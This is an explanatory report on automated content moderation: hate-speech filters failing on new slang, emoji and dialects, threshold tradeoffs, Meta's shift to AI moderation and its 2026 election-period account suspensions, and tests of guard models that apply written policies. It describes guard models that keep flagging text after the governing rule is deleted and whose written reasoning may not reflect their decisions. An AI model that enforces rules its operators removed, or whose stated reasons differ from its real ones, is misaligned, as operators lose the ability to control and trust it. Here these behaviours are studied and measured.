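HateCheck and HatemojiCheck are several years old. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on Chinese slang that turns ordinary words into insults. "Android", for example, is now a label for people the speaker considers low-class, in contrast to owners of Apple phones. The researchers compiled 974 such terms. A language model wrote example sentences, and people checked them. The final test had 490 toxic sentences and 134 harmless ones that also contained new slang.

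| System | Toxic sentences detected |
|---|---|
| Baidu's moderation service | 0% |
| Perspective API | 5.9% |
| Tencent's moderation service | 16.5% |
| Alibaba's two moderation services | 21.2% and 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% |

Perspective's overall accuracy implies that it passed 132 of the 134 harmless sentences. A platform that counted only false alarms would have considered Perspective nearly perfect, even though it missed 461 of the 490 toxic sentences.

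Perspective's accuracy was just 74% even on Chinese sentences without new slang, so novelty was not its only problem. The comparison is cleaner for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, because Cui and colleagues sorted the terms by whether they were already familiar to it. It detected 71% of toxic sentences with familiar terms and 52% of those with unfamiliar ones. One unfamiliar term, "spring mountain philosophy", comes from a television gala in February 2024, four months after the model's training data ends. People use it to mock those who scheme at others' expense. The model generated a different, false meaning for the term and labelled the sentence containing it safe.

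Many missed posts contain no new words. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024, then examined about 2,000 of the errors. Names for a group that the service did not recognise made up 8% to 15% of the recorded reasons for missed hate, depending on the service. Implicit hate, which expresses contempt without slurs or an explicit name for the group, made up 19% to 28%. The services also relied heavily on the names of groups. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless.

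It is harder to say whether dialects count as unfamiliar inputs. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model, and found that it gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as standard American English. Its average score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times as high. The model may have been trained on too little of the dialect, but its training labels may also have been wrong. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes earlier work by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which people were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning the author's likely dialect. If the training labels wrongly mark the dialect as offensive, adding more tweets labelled the same way would reinforce the error.

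Sabadin and colleagues also ran HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages on current open models. They tested the models on implicit hate and on harmless sentences that resemble hate, so the error rates are higher than they would be on everyday posts. The table shows results for the two larger models in three of the 11 languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
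|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Many people write Hindi in Latin letters online, and Qwen3Guard missed most of the hate speech written this way. It also flagged fewer harmless sentences in this form of Hindi than in English, so anyone who looked only at false alarms would think it treated Hindi speakers best.

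Using a larger model helped much less in Arabic and Hindi than in the other nine languages. In those nine, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for a version less than a tenth of the size. In Arabic, AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, close to chance. The sentences were clear enough to native speakers, whose balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) was 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi. PolyGuard's training data included both languages, so adding a language to the training data doesn't guarantee good results in it, especially if people also write it in another script.

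Two facts warrant caution. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard judge requests to chatbots, so social media posts are unfamiliar inputs for them. All three researchers also have ties to Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour and could benefit from criticism of word-based filters, although the researchers did not test its products.

### Who pays when the threshold moves

The simple filter gave the harmless chess comment an 82% probability of being hate speech. Suppose someone on the same site writes "I don't want to talk to an Android like you." The filter's training data didn't include "Android" as an insult, and the remaining words add only 0.5 to the starting value of −3. The total is −2.5, which gives a probability of 7.6%.

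| The filter removes comments above | Chess comment | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Stays | Stays |
| 80% | Removed | Stays |
| 5% | Removed | Removed |

No threshold gets both comments right, because the filter scores the insult lower than the chess comment. At 80%, the filter removes the chess comment and leaves the insult up for its target to read. Raising the threshold to 90% would keep the chess comment, but the insult would stay up too. Lowering it to 5% would remove the insult, along with every comment that contains even one of the four chess words.

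Changing the threshold can help when a filter ranks posts well. On ToxiGen's machine-written statements, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective had an AUROC of 0.83. At the threshold they used, it missed 75% of the hateful statements and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful statements but also flagged more harmless ones. The researchers recommend that providers give customers better guidance on choosing a threshold.

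The effect of a biased score also depends on the threshold. Suppose a post in standard American English scores 0.40 and a similar one in African American English scores 1.8 times as much, 0.72. A threshold of 0.8 would leave both posts up and 0.3 would remove both, but 0.7 would remove only the post in African American English. Ghimire argues that such a seemingly neutral threshold is more worrying than the score itself because it turns the bias into discrimination.

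Missed hate speech and wrongly removed posts sometimes harm the same people. Röttger and colleagues point out that a filter that misjudges reclaimed slurs penalises the communities that hate speech usually targets. Lowering the threshold to catch more hate speech against them would remove even more of their own posts.

### Adding examples and looking words up

Kirk and colleagues also tried to fix the emoji problem. They started with a classifier whose training data contained few emoji and asked ten people to write posts with emoji that it would mislabel. The writers then made a slightly altered version of each post with the opposite label, so that the classifier couldn't simply learn that a certain emoji means hate. The researchers retrained the classifier on these posts and repeated the process twice, producing 5,912 examples.

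In the first round, the classifier mislabeled more than 60% of the writers' original posts. After the classifier had trained on about 2,000 examples, that share fell by 24 percentage points. Accuracy on HatemojiCheck rose from 78% to 88%, and from 33% to 83% for hateful statements in which an emoji stood for the group. The classifier remained almost as good on posts without emoji. The next two rounds did not improve accuracy on HatemojiCheck, which was 87% after each.

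HatemojiCheck was separate from the training examples, so the gain was on emoji posts the classifier had not seen. But after the first and second rounds of retraining, the classifier still labelled more than half of neutral sentences such as "My new manager is a woman" as hateful.

Training a classifier against one set of tricks doesn't necessarily help it with the next. The emoji project continued an earlier one that had used the same method on ordinary text for four rounds. Di Bonaventura and colleagues included classifiers from each of those rounds in their test with newly coined words. The first-round classifier changed its label in 3.5% of cases, and the later ones in 5.0% to 6.5%. The first-round classifier also scored slightly higher than every later one on posts from 2017 to 2022.

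HateCheck scores didn't predict which models would handle changes in language either. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between HateCheck results and results on newly coined words was −0.07, and with results on posts from different years it was −0.27, both statistically compatible with zero. This fits a warning from Röttger and colleagues that a good HateCheck score shows only the absence of particular weaknesses, and that a fixed test can't measure how well a model adapts as language changes.

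Developers can let a model look up new terms instead of retraining it for each one. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to pick out a possibly unfamiliar term, send it to a search engine, and use the results to label the sentence and explain the label. The 1,595 training examples included 511 harmless sentences with new slang, so that the model wouldn't treat every new term as an insult.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Toxic sentences detected, known terms | Toxic sentences detected, unknown terms |
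|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 52% |
| Retrained without search | 91% | 85% |
| Retrained with search | 92% | 94% |

Retraining alone accounts for 33 of the 42 percentage points gained on unknown terms. The test terms were probably not in the training data, because the 484 toxic sentences with slang in the training set and the 490 in the test set add up to the 974 terms on the list. If they weren't, the model learned something general about how people turn ordinary words into insults.

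Without search, however, the model was sometimes right for the wrong reason. One insult, literally "ice deep underground", sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill", but the model took it to mean that someone was emotionally cold. A moderator who relied on that explanation would misunderstand the post. The paper doesn't report how often the version without search flagged harmless slang. Judging by its overall accuracy, the version with search passed 132 of the 134 harmless sentences.

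The test favours web search, because Cui and colleagues included a term only if the first page of Google results revealed its toxic meaning. A code word that appeared last week, or that only one small forum uses, would not have qualified. The 94% therefore applies to slang that is new to the model but already explained online.

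## Meta's automated moderation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can test a hate-speech filter with sentences they write themselves, but they can't see how a platform's live systems score a real post. For Facebook and Instagram, outsiders depend on what the owner, Meta, chooses to publish and what it admits after an error. Meta's systems process images, advertisements and the behaviour of whole accounts as well as text, and several of the best-known errors of 2026 involved accounts rather than individual posts.

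### Scores, thresholds and the review queue

Until January 2025, Meta's filters looked for violations of any of its rules. That month, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. Meta would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

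In December 2024, Meta removed millions of items every day, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). That would mean a precision of 80% to 90%, excluding large-scale spam. Meta then switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers additional signals and raised its thresholds. In some cases it also began to require several layers of review before a removal, though the report doesn't specify whether people or other programs carry out the reviews.

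Meta was also using language models to take posts out of its review queues when the models were highly confident that a post broke no rule. This left reviewers more time for posts that probably broke one.

Meta gives no values for its thresholds, so this example uses invented ones to show how such a system treats unfamiliar posts. The system removes every post with a hate-speech probability above 95%, drops those below 10% from the queue and sends the rest to human reviewers. The chess comment from the earlier example scored 82%, so it now reaches a reviewer, who would recognise the subject. The insult with the word "Android" scored 7.6%, so it leaves the queue even if its target has reported it. A harmless comment that scores 96% is still removed. With the higher threshold, reviewers can correct errors the system made with moderate confidence, but they never see the most confident ones,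 whether those are harmless posts it removed or hateful posts it dropped from the queue.

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. It's unclear whether this refers to the number of mistakes or to their share of all removals. The difference matters because Meta also acted on less content in a range of policy areas. If a platform removes a million posts with a 15% error rate, then cuts removals to 500,000 at the same rate, its mistakes fall from 150,000 to 75,000 without any improvement in accuracy. Meta also saw fewer appeals and restored less content, but that would be expected whether its systems had become more accurate or it had only removed fewer posts.

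Prevalence, Meta's estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules, rose only slightly. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to increased sharing and partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Bullying and harassment rose by about 0.01 percentage points, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Most other categories hardly changed. A new insult or code word would account for so few views that Meta could miss nearly every use of it without changing these figures.

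### The move to more advanced AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply reviewers. It promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently outperformed its current methods. People would still play a "key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

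In early results, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Each day, they also found 5,000 attempts to trick people into giving away their login details, none of which any review team had caught. In another case, they detected a likely account theft from a login at a new location, a password change and edits to the profile, each of which looks harmless to a reviewer on its own.

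Meta considers AI better suited than people to areas where opponents constantly change their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. Accuracy on past examples also predicts future accuracy least well in these areas. Meta's argument is still reasonable if the systems can recognise a scam by its purpose after the wording has changed, and if Meta can update them faster than it can retrain thousands of reviewers.

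According to the announcement, the systems can also adapt to changing slang, code words and emoji meanings, and they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta previously covered about 80 languages. The claim about slang is believable because Gemini 3 Flash did well in the Chinese test, but Meta gives no error rate for slang or for any individual language. PolyGuard's results in Hindi showed that a system can support a language without accurately judging content written in it.

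Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June. Wallace also reports that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of the work for some types of violation by the end of 2026. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a critical essay from a digital rights network, describes this goal more broadly, as a plan to replace 90% of all content moderation. The essay adds that Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May, including jobs in user safety.

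### Errors during two election campaigns

Meta had to explain several errors in October 2026, as Brazil and the United States prepared to vote. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court on 10 October, about two weeks before a runoff against Flávio Bolsonaro. It alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also cited an automatic translation that turned "Flávio futuro presidiário" ("Flávio, future prisoner") into "Flávio future president".

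Other complaints concerned different systems. Pipoca Moderna's *IA da Meta censura criações centradas em Lula* (2026) reports that WhatsApp's AI blocked images of Lula but allowed propaganda for Bolsonaro, and that Meta admitted a fault. *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026) describes allegations of account bans and reduced reach that seemed to affect Lula and his supporters disproportionately.

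Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta employees had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's. On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to treat the two equally. Meta later listed 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Wallace does not say how long it took to reverse the restrictions on Lula's posts.

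The cause of those restrictions is unknown. Meta's explanation suggests that software faults caused them, but Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which would be surprising if the faults were general. However, Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment, and a few unrelated faults could easily affect one candidate more than the other by chance.

Only the translation error suggests an unfamiliar input. "Future president" is probably much more common in election comments than "future prisoner", so the translation system may have produced the phrase that appeared more often in its training data. This explanation is a guess. The error also changed the apparent meaning of a comment but did not remove the comment.

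On 17 October, during a national day of action to encourage early voting, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump. The account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time for about 90 minutes. The organisers could not use it fully until 5:33 p.m., according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026).

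Meta apologised and gave two explanations. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, first attributed the suspension to very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). The next day, Stone wrote that a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags. He said the volume had risen in intense bursts to about four times the usual level, and Meta's security systems had misclassified the account's activity as bot traffic. Stone did not identify the tool or its operator. An automated review reversed the suspension after about an hour.

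If the second explanation is right, No Kings is the closest of the three cases to an unfamiliar input. Security systems have long dealt with spammers' bots, while a protest group using an AI tool to follow its own hashtags is newer. But a badly set threshold explains the facts equally well, since a simple rule that suspends any account whose reading activity quadruples would have had the same result without machine learning.

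The system also correctly detected that software was reading the pages, but it should have limited the tool's requests, which would have stopped the bursts and left the account visible. Meta's explanation doesn't involve a misread post, so the case is weak evidence about text classifiers.

The third case began on 27 October, a week before the US election. Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida, had an Instagram page for Latino voters called "Latinos Con Angie". It disappeared while the campaign was posting live from a rally in a county with a large Puerto Rican community. Instagram's notice cited its rules on "account integrity" and gave the campaign until 25 April 2027 to appeal, according to Carbonaro's *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (2026).

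According to Ferguson (2026) in *Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate's Instagram Page?*, Nixon said the page was back an hour later. An activist group put the outage at "well over an hour". McMorris (2026) noted in *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page* that Meta had still not publicly explained the suspension two days after it happened. Wallace reports that by 3 November Meta had blamed its automated systems.

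That explanation attributes the action to automation but doesn't include what triggered it, so the cause is unknown. A burst of live posts could have triggered the limit on posting frequency that Stone described in his first statement about No Kings. The notice concerned the account's integrity, so there is no sign that a classifier misread Spanish, though the page's language could still have been a factor because moderation systems are often less accurate outside English.

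Some of those affected suspect a political motive. Legum lists other suspensions of Trump's critics that Meta called mistakes, including those of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Meta calls the claim of political motive baseless. Legum's list can't show who is right without a count of Trump's supporters who were also wrongly suspended, which only Meta could supply.

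The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised the company before Nixon's page went down. It cited recurring failures involving No Kings and Lula's advertising accounts, according to The Rio Times' *Meta Oversight Board Flags 2 Election Errors* (2026). The board also said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings suspension.

Human review within two hours, as Meta promised in Brazil, would not have shortened the No Kings outage, which lasted about 90 minutes. It probably wouldn't have helped Nixon either. A person would have had to check the decision before it took effect to keep the accounts online during a protest or a rally.

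### Wrongful bans and rejected appeals

Other users found their bans much harder to reverse. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation from July. The investigation covered Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal that had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged Hanson's Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later received an automated reply rejecting the appeal and ruling out another review.

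Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost several accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. In a third case, Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later for copyright violations and restored it a second time.

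More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. The number shows how strongly users feel about the problem, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people can sign without having lost an account, and many who signed may have been banned correctly.

The evidence doesn't point to unfamiliar inputs in any of these cases. If the hackers posted illegal material, a classifier could have labelled it correctly, in which case the mistake was holding Rodney responsible for it. Meta's new systems are supposed to detect this kind of account theft. The causes of the other two bans are unknown.

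Meta replied that its older tools made all five bans the Times asked about. If so, the bans are not evidence against the new AI systems. But the reply doesn't explain why Hanson's appeal failed, around the time Meta said people would play a key role in such appeals, or why Rodney needed a newspaper's help. Users in the EU also have legal rights of appeal, which a later section covers.

An appeal is most useful when the second decision uses different information from the first. Running the same classifier on the same post would normally give the same answer, just as rerunning it on a mislabelled paper in OpenAlex would normally give the same label. In the No Kings case, an automated review corrected another program's mistake, but it presumably used additional information about the account or applied a different rule.

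A bug in the safety systems of Discord, a chat platform, may have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans since May 2026, according to *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026). Unlike a classifier's error on an unfamiliar input, this was a software fault, so more training examples or another label would not have prevented it.

Once engineers find a bug, they can correct the code and search their records for the accounts it affected. Discord could at least estimate how many accounts were affected. When a classifier mislabels an unfamiliar post, there may be no faulty line of code, and the record contains an ordinary label and score. Someone has to read the post again to discover the mistake. If software faults restricted Lula's accounts, Meta should be able to identify the other accounts they affected, especially since it described the faults as global.

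### Do people or programs make fewer mistakes?

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published interviews with several unnamed Meta employees who were worried about the company replacing human reviewers. They said that the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). One employee had tried several times to raise a problem with a moderation team before finding that the whole team was gone. The Guardian also reported an employee's warning that automated systems can make mistakes on a greater scale because they work faster than people.

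Suppose a new phrase appears in 10,000 harmless posts, and one in ten reviewers mistakes it for an insult. If the posts are divided evenly among the reviewers, they wrongly remove about 1,000. A single model that misclassifies the phrase could remove all 10,000 in minutes, and if it also handles the appeals, it will probably reject them. But once Meta knows about the mistake, it can fix one model faster than it can inform every reviewer.

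The employees can see problems that outsiders can't, but the layoffs give them a reason to be critical, and they report no error rates. Their point about languages agrees with the earlier tests in Arabic and Hindi, although those tests did not include Meta's systems.

Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, argues that both human and automated moderation have serious problems, and quotes the journalist Charles Arthur on the trauma that reviewers suffer from constant exposure to the worst posts. APC opposes the cuts because it fears that online abuse will turn into violence in poorer countries, but it also describes the existing work as underpaid, understaffed and inconsistent. A fair comparison would therefore set automated moderation against the reviewers Meta actually employed, who often had little time or support, rather than against an ideal expert.

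Meta told the Guardian that its AI systems average 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more actual violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The two figures together are better evidence than either alone, because a higher threshold could reduce wrongful removals by letting more violations through.

The statement doesn't break the results down by language or type of violation, or explain who decided which decisions were mistakes. It attributes the results to the "latest tests", although Meta had already given the same two figures in July. It also says Meta "began experimenting with" the systems this year, which understates their use if they were already handling half of review requests by June.

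Even if the average is correct, it cannot settle how the systems perform on rare new content. Suppose a test contains 100,000 posts, and 500 of them are of a new kind:

| Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 99,500 familiar | 4,975 (5%) | 3,980 (4%) |
| 500 new | 100 (20%) | 435 (87%) |
| All 100,000 | 5,075 | 4,415 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people overall, but it gets 87% of the new posts wrong, more than four times the human rate. An AI that did better than people on both familiar and new posts could have the same average. If it made 4,378 mistakes on familiar posts and 37 on new ones, the total would still be 4,415, but its error rate on new posts would be 7.4%.

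The average also depends on the mix of posts. If a crisis or an election raised the share of new posts from 0.5% to 5%, and the error rates in the table stayed the same, people would make 5,750 mistakes per 100,000 posts and the AI would make 8,150, or 42% more. So even if Meta measured its 13% correctly in a quiet month, its AI could still make more mistakes than people during a crisis or an election.

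A larger random sample is an inefficient way to measure moderation errors on new code words. If one post in 100,000 uses a new code word, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such posts. A test assembled before the code word existed would also contain none. Meta would have to deliberately collect new posts in many languages and have people who know the slang and the setting judge them soon after they appear. It would then need to report separate error rates for people and AI on those posts. Some of the reviewers whose jobs Meta is cutting would be well qualified for this work.

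## Language models that moderate from a written policy

Collecting and labelling new posts takes time, and in a crisis a platform may have only a few days. A language model can make this step unnecessary. The operator gives the model a rule in ordinary words and a post, and asks whether the post breaks it. The operator can change the rule by editing the text, without retraining the model.

In October 2025, OpenAI released two models of this kind that anyone can download, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train a conventional classifier on thousands of posts that people have labelled under the policy, without showing it the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from what the forbidden posts have in common. The new models take the policy and the post as separate inputs and produce a decision with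 the reasoning behind it. For example, a gaming forum could use them to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use them to find fake reviews.

The models still needed training in how to apply policies in general. OpenAI developed the training method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it rewarded for matching the judgements of human experts.

### Published results and limits

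In OpenAI's internal test, each text came with several policies, and a model got credit only if it was right about all of them. The larger model did this for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.2%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies. If each text had five policies and the mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right for only 47% of texts. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies, or separate results for policies unlike those used in training.

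A written policy seems to bring little advantage on familiar kinds of harm. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. On requests to chatbots, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averaged 89%, and Llama Guard 3, a Meta model with a fixed list of harms, averaged 87%. On chatbots' answers, both scored about 73%.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from a written policy, and that reasoning about every post is slow and expensive. In areas such as self-harm, it therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines. This brings back part of the original problem, because a small classifier might miss a post with a new code word, and Safety Reasoner would then never examine it. OpenAI sets these classifiers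 for high recall, which should reduce the risk.

The model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to its decision. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

### A rule for a mushroom forum

Suppose the operators of a forum for mushroom foragers notice members trusting chatbots to identify what they have picked. They add a rule:

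*Do not tell anyone that a wild mushroom is safe to eat because a chatbot identified it. Asking people to check a chatbot's answer is allowed.*

Llama Guard has no category for a post like "The chatbot says chanterelle, so get the butter hot." *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model first labels a text safe or unsafe and then, if the text is unsafe, chooses from a preset list of harms. The post doesn't look much like hate speech or a request for a weapon, so Llama Guard would probably label it safe. A model that works from a written policy could apply the new rule, including the exception for questions, the same afternoon.

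A month later, someone writes, "Boil them twice, pour away the water, and any mushroom is safe." This advice is dangerous because the poison in death caps survives boiling. But the post doesn't mention a chatbot, so it doesn't break the rule, and a confident label of "no violation" would be correct. Improving the model's accuracy or calibration wouldn't help, because the policy has no rule that covers this post.

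The operators could have banned all dangerous advice about eating mushrooms. That rule would cover the post about boiling, but the model would have to supply the facts about death caps and the standard for what counts as dangerous. It might remove a reasonable discussion of a species that upsets some people's stomachs.

Detailed rules seem to help. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested policies for four kinds of content, including exploitative material and financial claims. Average F1 was 0.68 without rules specific to the content area, 0.69 with a one-sentence description, and 0.75 with rules that a program drafted from web sources. Rules written by people did best overall. A program could therefore have drafted much of the forum's policy, but someone would still have had to tell it that boiling was a problem.

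### Do the models follow the rule they are given?

One way to check whether a model follows a written policy is to delete the rule that a text breaks and keep the rest. A model that follows the policy should then change its answer to "safe". Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) did this with three models in *LPG*. They also changed the order of the rules, which should not affect the answer. The models included DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically for policies that users write, and Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model.

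| Model | Answer changed to "safe" after the rule was deleted | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard was the most accurate model with the rules in their original order, but it usually kept labeling a text unsafe after the relevant rule was removed. On the mushroom forum, it might keep enforcing a rule that the operators had repealed. Sometimes a second rule may have covered the same text, so "unsafe" would still be correct, but that would have affected all three models.

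When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, the models called nearly everything safe, so the policy did affect their labels. DynaGuard may have learned to treat a list of rules as a sign that something is forbidden, then relied on its training to decide what was forbidden. The results for Qwen3-4B suggest that reasoning helps. Li and colleagues were introducing a competing model, and they did not run this test on gpt-oss-safeguard or any large model.

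They also tested models on PolicyGuardBench, a collection of rules for AI agents that use websites. Their own model had not been trained on it. Among the models they class as fixed-list, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 60%, ShieldGemma 35% and GuardReasoner 78%. DynaGuard-4B and their own model, which both use written policies, scored 77% and 78%, so the results don't show a clear advantage for written policies. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, did best with 88%.

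General ability may matter more than specialised safety training. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on real posts from the social network Bluesky, using the network's own policy, and found that specialised safety models did not outperform general-purpose ones. Llama Guard flagged many harmless posts and missed harmful ones. Shieldstral, which accepts custom policies, found most harmful posts but flagged too many harmless ones.

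Training on more policies helps a model mainly with policies similar to those it was trained on. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies to the training data raised a small model's score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test that covered the same area, but improved its scores only slightly on two other tests.

### When the right category is missing

Yu and colleagues tested a case closer to the boiling post. They randomly removed half the categories from each of several lists of harms, then gave models unsafe texts and images. The models had to decide whether each item fitted one of the remaining categories or none of them.

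When categories were removed from the list, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to force items into the remaining ones. On the three text datasets, GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 32% to 36% and Gemini's was 17% to 32%. The researchers' own model, ProGuard-7B, scored 57% to 68%. They had trained it on lists with missing categories, rewarding it for detecting that a category was missing and for suggesting a name close to the missing one.

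ProGuard's scores are less impressive next to a simple baseline. If half the items belonged to removed categories, a program that always answered "none of these" would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. The task was also easier than real moderation, because every item was known to be unsafe. On the mushroom forum, a model would first have to pick out the boiling post as harmful from thousands of ordinary cooking tips. But a model that can suggest a name for a new harm could still help the people who write the rules.

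### Confidence in the word "unsafe"

Language models that moderate content can generate any word, but researchers usually calculate their confidence by applying softmax to only the logits for "safe" and "unsafe". This makes the model a closed-set classifier with two labels, so an unfamiliar text can get a high score, as the seismology paper did.

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine such models on 12 datasets of chatbot requests and answers. Average calibration error ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on requests and from 11.4% to 28.0% on answers. Many models gave most of their labels with over 90% confidence. Calibration error also varied widely between datasets. The first Llama Guard's was 9% on one set of requests and 68% on another, so an operator couldn't have predicted the second figure from the first.

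Single words had a large effect on Llama Guard's output. It gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the input was only a blank space, but 18.2% when the input was only the word "unsafe", which is harmless on its own.

The researchers then tried three corrections. For temperature scaling, they chose a constant on one dataset and applied it to the others, as an operator might have to. Contextual calibration divides the two probabilities by those the model gives to a blank input. If a blank input gets 90% safe and 10% unsafe, a text with 60% safe and 40% unsafe gets scores of 0.67 and 4.0, which rescale to 14% safe and 86% unsafe. Batch calibration does something similar, using the model's average probabilities over many real texts.

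| Average calibration error | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, requests | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| WildGuard, requests | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| MD-Judge, answers | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

No method worked for every model, and contextual calibration nearly tripled the error of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model on answers.

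These models are from 2024 or earlier, and some newer ones do better. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a calibration error of 4.3% for a model that gives only a label, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was one of the strongest classifiers but not the best calibrated.

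Reasoning may make a model's confidence scores less useful. In the same test as the label-only model, 99.8% of a reasoning model's scores were practically zero or one. Such a model has probably settled on an answer before it writes the label, so it is almost certain of the label whether or not its reasoning is sound. With so few scores in between, moving the threshold changes little. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless texts, the model kept about a tenth of its recall. OpenAI's published results for gpt-oss-safeguard don't include calibration figures, so it's unclear whether its models have this problem.

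### Learning what is normal instead

A different approach is to describe acceptable text and flag whatever departs from it. In principle, this could catch a harm that nobody has written down. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, developed a method called T3, which needs no harmful examples:

1. Three language models turn each text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. T3 does this for about 40,000 acceptable texts, mostly instructions to chatbots, and for each new text.
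2. For each of the three models, T3 calculates four measures of how closely the new text is surrounded by acceptable ones. Two of them also depend on the other new texts in the same batch.
3. A statistical model learns which combinations of these 12 measures are normal for acceptable texts. T3 flags a new text if its combination is improbable.

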